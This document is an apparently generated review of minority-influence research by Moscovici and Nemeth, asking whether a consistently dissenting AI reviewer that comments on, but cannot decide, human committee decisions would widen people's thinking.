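# Consistent dissent from AI oversight systems: do Nemeth's findings on minority influence apply?

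## The question and the terms it needs

Minority influence is the change that one or a few dissenting members of a group cause in what the majority thinks or says. Serge Moscovici, a social psychologist in Paris, began to study it in the laboratory in the late 1960s, and Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, took the work in a new direction in the 1980s. Both found that a dissenter who sticks to a view can affect people who never openly agree with it. Their dissenters were human, but companies now also use AI systems to contest decisions. Few experiments have tested whether an AI system that keeps objecting has the same effect on the people in charge.

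Suppose that all five members of a company's investment committee intend to approve the purchase of a smaller firm. The committee has an AI reviewer, which processes the same papers as the members and can comment before a vote but cannot vote. At the first meeting, it objects that the price depends on sales growing faster than they ever have. The finance director answers, and the members move on. At the second meeting, it repeats the objection and adds that two of the company's earlier purchases disappointed for the same reason. Just before the vote, it objects a third time, noting that the committee turned down another firm in the spring over this kind of forecast. The members then approve the purchase by three votes to two.

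This is consistent dissent, which means disagreement that someone keeps up over time in a way that lets others see a principle behind it. The principle here is that the company should not pay for unprecedented growth.

The case is invented, but parts of it are real. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes a company that makes many acquisitions, where a director asks an AI system to argue against every deal. The article also quotes Pippa Begg, who runs a firm that makes and sells AI software for boards and expects such software to sit in on meetings one day and interrupt to disagree. Most of the uses Birchall found are more routine, such as summarising board papers and tidying up minutes.

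### Which way the oversight runs

In this report, an AI oversight system is an AI system that reviews human decisions and objects to some of them, while a person keeps the final say.

"AI oversight" more often means people overseeing AI than AI overseeing people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to reduce the risks of using the system for a particular task. People monitor what the system does and step in when they judge it necessary. In one of the paper's examples, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans and a senior radiologist audits its diagnoses. In an AI oversight system, as this report uses the term, the roles would be reversed, so the radiologist would read the scan and the software would contest the reading.

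European law also uses "oversight" to mean people overseeing AI. Under the AI Act's *Article 14*, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them and can disregard, override or reverse their output. The duty starts in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others; lawmakers had originally set August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An AI oversight system that counts as high-risk will also fall under Article 14, so its objections will go to people who must be free to set them aside. The article also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Researchers who study minority influence start from the opposite worry, that people give a sound objection too little thought.

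The "final say" in the definition rules out some systems that look similar. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) examines professional baseball's challenge system, in which an automated ruling can overturn the umpire's call on a pitch. Nobody has to persuade the umpire, so the question of influence hardly arises. An AI with a vote is a more awkward case, because it can tip a close decision without changing anyone's mind. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI board member called SKAI voting rights in 2025, Birchall reports, though the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law.

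The word "some" also matters. If a system objects to every deal, as the one at the acquisitive company does on request, the fact that it objected to a particular deal gives no information about that deal, though the system's arguments may still be good.

### What it means to weigh an objection

Whether the five members weighed what the AI reviewer told them depends on what counts as weighing it. The decision may change, a member's estimate may move with or without a change in the decision, or a member may re-examine the issue and still reject the objection.

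Changes of decision are the easiest to record. For example, in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people choose an option, see what an AI system recommends and may then choose again. They score 1 if they switch to the recommended option and 0 otherwise. By that standard, the reviewer persuaded two committee members but failed to stop the purchase.

To follow an estimate, researchers use the weight of advice: how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the adviser's, as a share of the gap between them. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gives it as

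weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a committee member first estimates a 40 per cent chance that the purchase will lose money. The reviewer estimates 60 per cent, and the member then moves to 45. The weight on the reviewer's advice is (45 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.25, so the final estimate is one quarter advice and three quarters first opinion. This is fairly typical in research on advice-taking, where the mean weight in Yaniv's first study was 0.27.

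How far a member's estimate must move to change their vote depends on their threshold. Suppose members vote against any purchase they think is more likely than not to lose money. A member who starts at a 40 percent chance of loss and hears an estimate of 60 percent must give that advice a weight above 0.5 before their vote changes. At a weight of 0.25, the objection raises their estimate to 45 percent but leaves their vote the same, so the minutes will not record its effect.

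The formula also leaves things out. Say that all five members began at 40, and that they responded to the reviewer's 60 as follows.

| Member | Response to the objections | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Takes over the reviewer's figure without rereading anything | 60 | 1.00 | Against |
| B | Moves a little | 45 | 0.25 | For |
| C | Ignores the objections | 40 | 0 | For |
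| D | Rethinks the whole purchase and decides that the forecast is sound | 40 | 0 | For |
| E | Rethinks the whole purchase, decides that the forecast is sound, but finds that the main supplier can walk away after a sale | 60 | 1.00 | Against |

C and D both score 0, although D has done all that a conscientious committee member should. A and E both score 1, although A deferred to a machine and E rejected its argument and found a better one. The committee's average weight is 0.45, which matches none of the five members' weights. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) addresses part of this problem by modelling separately how often people decline advice, adopt it whole or settle somewhere in between. That would separate B from the rest, but not C from D or A from E.

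*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments confirming that advice can matter even when its measured weight is zero. When the advice was close to people's own first estimates, they often kept those estimates but became more confident in them. The measure therefore misses some effects of advice. But this advice reassured people, and a dissenter does the opposite, so the finding does not show that disagreement makes people think.

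An experiment with AI dissenters comes closer. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss questions with three AI agents. When one agent kept dissenting while the other two backed the participant, participants' opinions on factual questions changed the least and the most slowly. Lee and Lee suggest that the lone dissenter made people deliberate more. They may be right, and some participants' written comments fit this explanation. But the experiment tracked opinion and confidence from round to round, not deliberation, and participants may have kept their opinions because two agents agreed with them.

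To detect re-examination directly, researchers have to look at the information people seek out, the considerations they list on each side, or the solutions they find that nobody had proposed.

A single estimate, given aloud right after the objection, could also mislead us about both B and C. B's move to 45 might be compliance, which means agreeing in public without changing one's private view, and B might be back at 40 by the evening. C might say 40 in the meeting but start to doubt the forecast a week later.

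### Moscovici's claim and Nemeth's

Moscovici was interested in effects like C's delayed doubt, and Nemeth in effects like E's discovery. Their claims differ in what dissent is supposed to make people think about, but people who cite the two together often merge the claims into one, that dissent "makes people think".

Moscovici's account focuses on the minority's position. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, argued that consistency shows a minority to have a clear view, to be committed to it and to be unwilling to compromise. The majority at first assumes that the minority is wrong. If the minority persists, people begin to suspect that it may be partly right, and they check its claim against the facts, trying to "see or think what the minority saw or thought". They avoid agreeing aloud, because that would make them deviants too, so their views change mostly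 in private, and often later. Moscovici called this private, delayed or indirect change "conversion". People may not notice that it has happened to them.

Moscovici and Personnaz added that the conflict is more intense when people cannot easily dismiss the minority's judgement, for example by putting it down to bad intentions or a physical handicap. People have many easy ways to dismiss an AI reviewer's judgement. They can point out that software makes mistakes, that the vendor has a product to sell, or that somebody may have set the system up to object.

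Nemeth holds that people respond to a dissenting minority by thinking about the issue itself. Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016) set out the reasoning in *Minority Influence*. People who face a dissenting majority fear being wrong and meeting disapproval, and the stress narrows their attention to the majority's answer. This leads to convergent thinking, in which they consider the issue only from the angle that others have proposed. A dissenting minority causes less stress, since people assume that it is mistaken and know that it can do little to them. Their attention widens, and they turn to divergent thinking, in which they consider the issue from several sides, including ones that the dissenter did not raise. Moscovici expected minorities to provoke close scrutiny of their position, but Nemeth considers such scrutiny more typical of how people respond to majorities.

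The two claims differ most clearly in what they predict when the dissenter is wrong. Suppose the sales forecast is sound. If Moscovici is right, the members test the reviewer's doubt about the forecast and either clear it up or come to share it, even though it has no basis. If Nemeth is right, somebody may do what E did, and the company gains from a mistaken objection. Nemeth's overview, *Minority Influence Theory*, states that dissenters stimulate divergent thought "even when they are wrong".

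Whether a company should install an AI reviewer depends partly on which claim applies to AI. If only Moscovici's does, the reviewer is about as useful as it is accurate, but if Nemeth's does, a reviewer with a mediocre record could still be worth installing, provided that the members do not tire of it.

The two claims also need different evidence. A private shift towards the AI system's position, measured after a delay, would support Moscovici's claim. Support for Nemeth's claim would have to come from considerations that neither the committee nor the AI system had already raised. An experiment that reports only the weight of advice might bear on Moscovici's claim if it takes the final estimate privately and late enough. It has little bearing on Nemeth's claim, and E shows how it could mislead.

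### Three views of AI dissent

Three views compete over how people respond to an AI system that keeps objecting, and they part over what the reviewer's third objection adds.

One view is that a consistent AI dissenter has the same effect as a human one, so by the third objection its persistence is itself a reason to look again at the issue.

Another view is that a machine built to object is a devil's advocate, so the members learn nothing new from its third objection. This view draws on Nemeth's own work. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), in *Better Than Individuals?*, hold that dissent should be authentic if it is to widen people's thinking, meaning that the dissenter believes the view being argued. They find that dissent assigned as a role works less well. Some designers have adopted the role anyway. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in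 Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, modelled an AI system on the devil's advocate and had it post counterarguments in four-person group chats.

The remaining view is that people treat AI dissent as advice and weigh it against their own estimate according to how accurate they think the system is. On this view, a third objection influences them only to the extent that it adds new evidence.

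## What Nemeth and Moscovici found

Moscovici's and Nemeth's claims rest on laboratory experiments from between 1969 and 1990. Many of the participants were students, and the disagreement was often about the colour of a slide.

When Moscovici began, social psychologists mostly studied how groups get individuals to conform. Solomon Asch had set the pattern in the 1950s by asking students which of three lines matched another line, after confederates (people secretly working for him) had all given the same wrong answer. Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, reported that students conformed on about a third of these trials. The usual explanation was that people depend on others for information and approval, and a large group can supply more of both than a small one. If that were the whole explanation, two dissenters should have no influence on four people.

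### The blue slides

Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux tested this in *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority in a Color Perception Task* (1969). Each group had four real participants and two confederates. All six first passed a colour vision test, so that a strange answer would be harder to blame on bad eyesight. They then judged the colour of slides aloud over 36 trials. Every slide was blue, and only the brightness varied. In some groups the confederates called every slide green, and in others they called two thirds of the slides green and the rest blue.

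With consistent confederates, 8.42 per cent of the participants' answers were "green", against 0.25 per cent in a control group without confederates. That is about three trials in 36 for the average participant, a small effect compared with Asch's. With inconsistent confederates, the figure was 1.25 per cent, which did not differ reliably from the control group's.

Participants then took another colour test alone, sorting 16 discs into blue and green. Three discs were plainly blue, three were plainly green and ten were in between. *Active Minorities and Social Influence* (Russ, 1987), a thesis that reviews the early experiments, reports that 37 of the 40 participants called blue discs green more often than the control group did. Butera and colleagues report no such shift among people who had heard the inconsistent confederates.

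Moscovici took the shift as a sign that people had come to see the colours differently and weren't just agreeing aloud with the confederates. This may be right, but a sorting test can't show whether people saw the discs differently or only counted more shades as "green".

In *Studies in social influence III*, Moscovici and Lage (1976) added a comparison that the first experiment lacked by testing a majority of confederates. They grouped four confederates with two participants and kept the rest of the procedure much the same. The table compares the results with those from 1969.

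| Confederates | Year | Participants' "green" answers | Shift in the later colour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of six, consistent | 1969 | 8.42% | Yes |
| Two of six, inconsistent | 1969 | 1.25% | No |
| Two of six, consistent | 1976 | 10.07% | Yes |
| Two of six, inconsistent | 1976 | 0.75% | No |
| Four of six, consistent | 1976 | 40.16% | No |
| Four of six, inconsistent | 1976 | 12.07% | No |

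A consistent majority drew four times as many green answers as a consistent minority. Even an inconsistent majority drew slightly more green answers in public than the consistent minority. But only the people who had faced the consistent minority sorted the colours differently afterwards. Moscovici's distinction between compliance and conversion draws heavily on this result.

An AI reviewer usually dissents alone, so it matters whether one dissenter is enough to influence others. Nemeth, Wachtler and Endicott tested this in a 1977 experiment that Latane and Wolf describe. They put six participants together with one, two, three or four confederates who called blue slides "blue-green". The share of "blue-green" answers rose above the control group's in every case, even with only one confederate. But it is much easier to believe that a blue slide is "blue-green" than that it is "green", which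 may be why one confederate was enough.

### Why a minority would change people in private

According to Moscovici's conversion theory, majorities and minorities influence people differently because they direct attention to different things. When most of the group disagrees with them, people compare answers to find out why they differ and how to fit in again. They can do this without looking closely at the slide, and they no longer have a reason to agree once the majority has gone. When a minority persistently disagrees with them, they check its answer against the slide itself, which Butera and colleagues call validation, and they may change their minds in private.

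Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) looked for such a change in colour afterimages, which people would find hard to fake. Anyone who stares at a colour and then at a white screen sees an afterimage in roughly the complementary colour, so the afterimage of green differs from that of blue. Participants judged blue slides and their afterimages beside one confederate, who kept calling the slides green. The experimenters presented this as the majority view by telling some participants that 81.8 per cent of earlier participants had seen green, and as a minority view by telling others that the figure was 18.2 per cent.

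Hardly anyone said "green" in either case. But when the confederate represented a minority, participants reported afterimages closer to those of a green slide, and the change was larger after the confederate had left the room. Taken at face value, this result is the most striking evidence for conversion, because people seem to have changed what they saw while denying that they saw it. Researchers soon disputed the result, and Latane and Wolf were already citing two experiments from 1980 that did not support Moscovici's distinction between public and private influence.

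### Consistency is more than repetition

The dissenters in the 1969 experiment were consistent in a simple way, giving the same answer 36 times. In 1974, Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki asked whether people respond to the repetition itself or to something they infer from it. They again grouped two confederates with four participants, showed them blue slides of varying brightness, and told everyone to name all the colours they saw.

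According to Russ, some confederates said "green" every time and others said "green-blue" every time. Some said "green" to a random half of the slides and "green-blue" to the other half. The rest also gave each answer half the time, but based it on brightness, saying "green-blue" to the 14 brightest slides and "green" to the 14 dimmest, or the other way round.

Confederates who followed the rule had more influence than those who answered at random or always said "green". Participants also considered them more organised, trustworthy and confident. The comparison with random answers is cleaner, because both groups of confederates gave the same two answers equally often and differed only in their pattern. The advantage over constant "green" is weaker evidence for the effect of the pattern, because confederates who followed the rule gave the milder answer, "green-blue", half the time, and those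 who gave it for every slide had about as much influence.

Even so, the experiment gives a reason to define consistent dissent by the principle behind it. Nemeth (1982) concludes in *Estabilidad de la posición de una facción e influencia* that a minority needs people to see it as convinced of a stable position, and that there are subtler ways to achieve this than repetition. The AI reviewer in the committee example did something similar when it linked its objection to a deal the members had turned down in the spring.

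Repeating a position can also reduce a dissenter's influence. In experiments by Moscovici and Faucheux, which Russ recounts, people looked at drawings and said whether they preferred to go by size, colour, shape or line. A confederate always answered "colour", and others began to choose colour more often. In a later version, an assistant wrote everyone's answers on a large board, where all could see that the confederate gave the same answer for every drawing. This time the others chose colour less often in the second half of the 64 trials than in the first. Moscovici and Faucheux concluded that people stop following a dissenter whose position clearly has nothing to do with the facts.

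### An argument about money

Colour judgements involve no arguments, and little depends on them. Nemeth and Wachtler studied a setting more like a committee in *Creating the Perceptions of Consistency and Confidence* (1974), where groups of men acted as juries in a compensation case. A washing-machine repairman had broken his leg in a customer's home through the customer's negligence. Insurance had covered his lost wages and hospital bills, and he was suing for pain, suffering and worry.

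Before the discussion, the participants wanted to award $14,670 on average, and none would go below $8,000. A confederate argued for $3,000. He sat at the head or the side of a rectangular table, and either chose the seat himself or was assigned it by the experimenter.

The confederate had influence only when he chose the head seat. He had none when he was told to sit there, so the position itself cannot explain the effect. Participants saw him as more confident when he had chosen the seat, and Nemeth and Wachtler thought this perceived confidence made him persuasive. The experiment is early evidence that people infer a dissenter's conviction from what he freely chooses to do. The dissenter doesn't have to be liked to have this influence. Russ reports that participants abused the confederates, and that one offered to break a confederate's leg after the session to show him how much it hurt.

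Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues (1990), in *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information*, recall that no participant lowered his award while the group deliberated. The confederate's influence appeared only in private judgements and in judgements on related cases.

Nemeth and Wachtler suspected that $3,000 was too far from what everyone else had in mind, and that a less extreme figure would have had some effect from any seat. They did not test this in the experiment.

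Nemeth also writes that minority influence tends to develop slowly. People often conform to a majority on the first trial, but a minority rarely moves anyone early on and is mostly laughed at. It has to keep objecting after its first attempt. One member of the majority may then waver or come over, and others follow one after another.

### From winning people over to making them think

By the 1980s, Nemeth was more interested in how well people think after hearing a minority's position than in whether they adopt it. Nemeth and colleagues summarise her 1986 theory as tracing convergent and divergent thinking to three differences between majorities and minorities: majorities cause more stress, people assume that majorities are more likely to be right, and people are motivated to believe this.

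When most of a group disagrees with someone, that person focuses on whether to trust the group or themselves and overlooks other possible answers. People can ignore a minority that gives up, but one that persists creates enough conflict to make them reconsider. Since they don't expect the minority's answer to be correct, they have no reason to limit their search to it.

On this theory, it helps that people think the dissenter is wrong. People might therefore respond to an AI system they believed was nearly always right as Nemeth expects them to respond to a majority, by studying its answer and little else. None of her experiments tested this, but it follows from applying the theory to AI.

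#### Hidden figures, word associations and letter strings

Nemeth and Wachtler (1983), in *Creative problem solving as a result of majority vs minority influence*, gave people an embedded-figures task, which involved finding a simple shape hidden in more complicated drawings. People who heard a majority propose answers tended to adopt exactly those answers. People who heard a minority adopted its answers less often, but they found solutions that the minority had not offered and that they would not have found alone. These solutions also tended to be correct, which suggests that people were not just guessing more freely.

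Nemeth and Kwan (1985) used blue slides again in an experiment on originality. They exposed people to a majority or a minority that called the slides green, then asked for associations to the words "blue" and "green". People exposed to the minority gave more associations and less common ones. Among people exposed to the majority, associations after the first were even more conventional than the control group's. The dissenters were plainly wrong about the slides, so the experiment supports Nemeth's claim that dissenters can be useful even when they are wrong.

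In 1987, Nemeth and Kwan made the clearest comparison between the two kinds of thinking. They showed people strings of letters such as "tNOWap" and asked for the first three-letter word they noticed. Everybody read the capitals from left to right and answered "now". Participants then learned that either a majority or a minority of their group had read the capitals backwards and seen "won". Finally, they made as many words as they could from a series of strings.

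People who believed that a majority had read backwards found more words that way but fewer by other methods, and their total was no higher than that of a control group that had heard of no dissent. People who believed that a minority had read backwards used that method too, but they also read forwards and mixed the order of the letters (which would turn "now" into "own"), and they found more words overall. The dissent helped them because they added the new method to their old one instead of replacing it, as the first group had.

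Nemeth and colleagues also cite a study from outside Nemeth's laboratory, in which Mucchi-Faina, Maass and Volpato asked students in Perugia for ways to promote the city's image abroad. Students who had seen an original proposal from a minority came up with more original ideas. When the original proposal came from a majority, students produced fewer ideas, and mostly conventional ones.

#### Remembering words

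The letter-string results do not show whether dissent has to be consistent, because Nemeth routinely used repeated dissent in her experiments. Nemeth and colleagues varied the consistency of dissent in two experiments on memory.

The first experiment had 66 participants, all women studying introductory psychology, in groups of four. They heard three lists of 14 words and wrote down the first category they noticed in each. Every list had four fruits and two words from each of five other categories, such as birds and tools. The fruits came at the beginning and the end, so nearly everyone wrote "fruits". The experimenters then told some of the women that one person in the group had noticed birds first, and told others that three people had. Some heard this about one list only and others about all three. Then all the women listened to the 42 words again in a new order and wrote down as many as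 they could remember.

| What participants heard | Share of the 42 words recalled | Share of 30 new words recalled |
|---|---|---|
| A minority noticed birds, three times | .60 | .63 |
| A minority noticed birds, once | .54 | .62 |
| No feedback (control group) | .48 | .54 |
| A majority noticed birds, once | .51 | .56 |
| A majority noticed birds, three times | .39 | .51 |

People exposed to consistent minority dissent recalled about five more of the original words than the control group, and those exposed to consistent majority dissent recalled about four fewer. A single exposure to either kind of dissent made no reliable difference.

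The women recalled more birds, the dissenter's category. They also recalled more tools, furniture, clothing and transport, which neither the dissenter nor the majority had mentioned (.56 against .41 in the control group). Moscovici's account would suggest that they only looked more closely at the dissenter's category, in which case they should have remembered more birds and little else. The result is good evidence for the broader attention Nemeth described, at least in a memory test.

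The women next heard 30 new words, and these results give less support to the importance of consistency. A single report of minority dissent improved recall almost exactly as much as three, and both groups did reliably better than the control group. Nemeth and colleagues still describe consistency as necessary, but half of their results suggest that a single report of dissent can be enough.

The second experiment, with 91 women, tested two kinds of inconsistent dissent. In one, the dissenter noticed birds, then fruits like everyone else, then birds again. In the other, the dissenter always disagreed with the majority but switched from birds to tools and back. Neither reliably improved recall over the control group. A dissenter who stuck to birds did improve it, which suggests that constant disagreement is not enough if the dissenter's position keeps changing.

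The effect was much smaller in the second experiment. Recall of the original words was .50 after consistent dissent and .46 in the control group, a gain of less than two words. Averaged over both lists, the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which can detect improvement but not harm. The overall difference between the conditions narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .059). The experiment did rule out one rival explanation, that people remember more when most of the group agrees with them and they feel good about it. Women who heard that everyone had noticed fruits remembered no more than women who heard nothing.

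What happened in these experiments also barely counts as dissent. Nobody argued, and nobody could be wrong about which category she had noticed first. The participants never heard from the dissenter, whom the experimenters had invented. Even this slight disagreement had an effect, which is encouraging for people who hope that an AI system's objections could do the same. But those objections come with reasons that someone has to answer, so results from word lists may be a poor guide to their effect.

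### Who had to decide

In most of these experiments, people gave answers, solved puzzles or remembered words, and nothing depended on the results. The mock juries come closest to real decisions, and dissenting minorities do worse in them than in the other experiments.

Nemeth describes 37 six-person juries that discussed a first-degree murder case. The researchers used no confederates. They asked people for their verdicts beforehand and formed groups that split four to two, so the dissenters believed what they were saying. When the two dissenters favoured acquittal, they won in seven groups, lost in seven and deadlocked the other five. When they favoured conviction, they won in only one of 18 groups. Dissenters may have done better arguing for acquittal because jurors in a criminal trial are supposed to acquit if they have doubts.

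Nemeth's team also counted the comments on each side. When one verdict led by more than seven comments, it won in all but one of the groups, regardless of how many people had made the comments. Two jurors facing four would each have to speak twice as often as each opponent to keep level. An AI reviewer could easily produce that many comments. But a correlation in mock juries does not show that making more comments wins arguments, since people who are winning may talk more.

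The team ran further mock trials in a real courtroom, with a judge and witnesses. Every jury reached the verdict that most of its members had favoured in the first vote. Nemeth compares this with Kalven and Zeisel's study of real juries, where more than 90 per cent of verdicts matched the first-vote majority. Some of the outvoted jurors in the mock trials may have changed how the others thought, but they did not change the verdicts.

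These jurors were also equals, and in some groups the majority could not finish without the minority's consent. Russ tested the effect of requiring that consent with the case of the injured repairman, using a confederate whose figure was either close to the group's or far from it. The confederate had the most influence when the figure was close and the jury had to be unanimous, and the least when the figure was close but a majority vote was enough. People apparently conceded more to a reasonable dissenter when they needed that person's vote.

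An AI system that can object but not vote is in the weaker of those positions, because the person with the final say never needs its agreement. There is often no jury to persuade either. None of these experiments had someone in charge listen to a dissenter of lower standing and then decide alone.

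## How well the human findings have held up

We have little reason to ask whether AI dissenters affect people as human ones do unless the human effect is real. Parts of it look solid, but the most striking evidence for conversion has failed to replicate, and a meta-analysis of 97 experiments supports a narrower claim than the one people usually cite.

### The afterimage dispute

In the afterimage experiments of 1980, participants rated each afterimage on a scale from 1 (yellow, closer to the afterimage of blue) to 9 (purple, closer to the afterimage of green). In the second experiment, the average rating rose from 5.10 to 6.59 when the confederate represented a minority and fell slightly, from 5.06 to 4.71, when she represented a majority. Each condition had only 14 students, and their ratings varied a lot. Moscovici and Personnaz called the effect "more suggestive than it is firmly established".

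Two other teams published replications the same year, as Butera and colleagues recount. Doms and Van Avermaet found the shift after a minority, but also after a majority. Sorrentino, King and Leo tested only minority influence and found the shift only in participants who were suspicious of the experiment.

Both results suggest that attention caused the shift. People who hear a blue slide called green, or who suspect a trick, will probably look harder at the slide. Moscovici and Personnaz describe the slide's colour as "cyanic", and much of the light it let through was green. Looking harder at it could therefore move the afterimage towards the one green produces, regardless of who had called the slide green.

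In *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* (1995), Martin tested this explanation with a slide that really was blue. If attention was responsible, the afterimages should shift the other way, towards the complement of blue. They did, whether the confederate represented a majority or a minority. In 1998, Martin published five more attempted replications under the same main title. The original shift appeared with both majorities and minorities, and was stronger in suspicious participants.

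Moscovici and Personnaz had answered Doms and Van Avermaet in a note added just before their own article went to press. They pointed out that the majority in the replication had produced an afterimage effect only after the confederate left the room, so her leaving might have caused a separate effect. This was a reasonable reply to one unfavorable result, but Martin's experiments make it hard to defend. They also wrote that even a complete refutation would not prove conformity and innovation to be the same, because "There are limits to what the laboratory can say against reality," an argument that would protect the theory from any experiment.

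The replications undermine the claim that a minority changes what people see, but the evidence for conversion does not depend on afterimages. Butera and colleagues describe a study in which Tafani and colleagues (2003) exposed people to an unusual definition of drugs, held by either a majority or a minority. More people openly followed the majority, but the minority did more to change their underlying idea of what a drug is, and its effect was still there ten days later.

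### Who makes people think harder

Moscovici expected people to examine a minority's position closely and to go along with a majority's without much thought. In 1987, Mackie found roughly the opposite. Participants who favoured keeping a military balance in the Western Hemisphere heard a recorded discussion with four arguments on each side, then learned which side most students took. Those who disagreed with the majority moved towards its view, both in private and on related questions. The change lasted at least a week and tended to be greater in those who had thought more about the majority's arguments, so it was not just compliance.

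Baker and Petty (1994) varied the quality of a message's arguments, a common way to test whether people are thinking about it. Strong arguments should persuade people more than weak ones only if people are paying attention. Argument quality mattered more to students when a majority supported higher tuition fees than when a minority did, and the reverse was true for lower fees. Baker and Petty's explanation is that students are surprised when most other students want higher fees or only a few want lower ones, so they look more closely at the reasons.

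Other experiments continued to find that people thought more about minority messages. Robin Martin and Miles Hewstone suggested in 2003 that the results conflicted because the topics differed. Mackie and Baker and Petty had used messages that went against the participants' own interests, while most of the experiments that favoured Moscovici had not. In Martin and Hewstone's own experiments, participants thought more about a majority's message when it argued for a single European currency, which they expected to leave them worse off, and more about a minority's message when it argued for legalising voluntary euthanasia.

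In 2008, Martin and Hewstone added a second condition, how much thought the setting demands. When a topic matters little to people, they use shortcuts such as "most people are probably right", and the majority wins. When it matters a great deal, they think carefully about the message, whoever it comes from. A minority has the advantage that Moscovici described only when the topic matters moderately. The attitudes it produces then also last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better. Butera and colleagues report that experiments supported these predictions, but the model is hard to refute unless researchers settle in advance how much thought a setting demands.

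Neither condition helps the AI reviewer on the investment committee. A large purchase matters a great deal to the people approving it, so by this model they would consider an objection carefully whether it came from one member or most of them. If the members want the deal for personal reasons, such as a bonus, the objection goes against their interests, and in that case majorities get more thought than minorities. Martin and Hewstone did not study boards or AI, so these conclusions follow only if their model extends to both.

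de Vries, de Dreu and colleagues (1996), in *Majority and minority influence*, are more pessimistic about minorities. They propose that people usually dismiss a minority without much thought, because disagreeing with a few others does little to shake their confidence. They expect people to look closely only when something makes the minority hard to ignore, and consistency is one of the things that can.

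An earlier experiment by De Dreu and De Vries showed another way to make a minority hard to ignore. Students considered a case for introducing a university admission exam. Some had to divide 100 points between that position and their own, while others could give each position up to 100 points. Among students who had to divide the points, the case changed views on the related question of student grants more when it came from a minority than when it came from a majority. A company could try something similar by making committee members score an objection against their own case before they vote. This would take little effort, and it relies on the procedure rather than on how people feel about the dissenter.

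### What 97 experiments add up to

The broadest test of minority influence is a 1994 meta-analysis by Wood, Lundgren and colleagues, which pooled 97 experiments. Reviews published in 2000, 2001 and 2016 rely on it. Its most important distinction is between direct and indirect measures. If someone argues that corporations are mainly to blame for pollution, a direct measure is whether people agree. An indirect measure might be whether they think individuals are mainly to blame, a question on which they can move towards the argument without noticing.

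Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996) summarise the results in *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence*. People who had heard a minority agreed with it more than people who had heard no message, by a small or moderate amount on direct measures and significantly more on indirect ones. Majorities had more influence than minorities on direct measures, but the two were equally influential on indirect measures.

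This supports Moscovici's claim that a minority has more influence than people openly admit, but not the other half of his theory, that majorities produce only surface agreement. If that were true, minorities should have had more influence than majorities on the indirect measures.

The meta-analysis also found that, on direct measures, people agreed with minorities about as much in private as in public. Some experiments do show a gap. Maass and Clark, for instance, found that people moved towards the majority on gay rights when they expected others to see their answers, and towards the minority when they put their answers in a ballot box. But across the 97 experiments, fear of what others would think does not explain people's reluctance to agree with minorities. Wood's team concluded that people don't want to side with a deviant group even in their own minds. Later authors often describe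 this result imprecisely. De Dreu and Beersma (2001), in *Minority Influence in Organizations*, cite the meta-analysis as showing much stronger influence on private than on public measures, although the gap Wood's team describes is between indirect and direct ones.

An experiment by Pérez and Mugny, which De Dreu and Beersma describe, illustrates indirect influence. Spanish schoolgirls heard a minority argue in favour of abortion. Their views on abortion changed a little, but their views on birth control, which the message was not about, changed substantially. On the investment committee, the equivalent would be for members to approve the purchase, sincerely believing that the AI reviewer was wrong, and then be stricter about the sales forecast in the next deal. An anonymous ballot on the first purchase would not detect this influence.

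Even the indirect effect has limits. It exceeded the direct effect when the minority was an unusual social group, such as gay students or an international feminist organisation. When the experimenters defined the minority only by number, for example as the 18 per cent who held an opinion, agreement was about the same on direct and indirect measures. Wood (2000), in *Attitude change*, adds that minorities often have no effect even on indirect measures, and that people sometimes move away from a minority's view. In her view, the most consistent finding is that being a minority reduces a source's influence, which fits poorly with the idea that a few determined dissenters can be expected to win people over.

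### Nemeth's claim in groups that talk

Nemeth claims that minorities widen people's thinking and majorities narrow it. Martin and Hewstone (1999), in *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving*, tested both claims and found support only for the first, which is the one that matters for dissent. Participants read a problem with one of three solutions, then solved another problem with a similar structure. People who heard that a minority endorsed a solution were more likely to find the best answer to the new problem, even if the minority's own solution was a worse one. If majorities narrow thinking, people who heard that a majority endorsed a solution should have carried it over to the new problem more often, but they did not.

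Like most of Nemeth's experiments, the experiment above involved no discussion. Smith (1993), in *Minority and Majority Influence in Freely Interacting Groups*, studied real disagreement using 30 groups of five students. In ten groups, everyone wanted English to be the official language of the United States. One member opposed this in another ten groups, and two members opposed it in the remaining ten. After discussing the question for about seven minutes, the students rated their support on a scale from −50 to 50 and listed arguments on each side. They then listed arguments about whether gay couples should be allowed to marry, which they had not discussed.

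| Group | Change in majority members' support | Dissenters' move towards the majority | Arguments majority members listed on the topic discussed | Arguments they listed against their own view on the new topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dissenter | 5.00 (more extreme) | – | 6.74 | 1.64 |
| One dissenter | 0.88 (more extreme) | 25.00 | 7.93 | 2.60 |
| Two dissenters | −3.17 (less extreme) | 8.00 | 7.70 | 2.43 |

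The dissenters won over only two of the 70 people who faced them. But unanimous groups became more extreme, and the dissenters stopped the rest of their groups from doing so. This effect is visible only in comparison with unanimous groups. An earlier study by Tindale and colleagues had no such comparison, and because most majorities with dissenters became more extreme, the dissenters seemed to have had no influence. Smith later published an article on the subject with Tindale and Dugoni, which, according to De Dreu and Beersma, also found less extreme decisions in groups with a dissenting minority.

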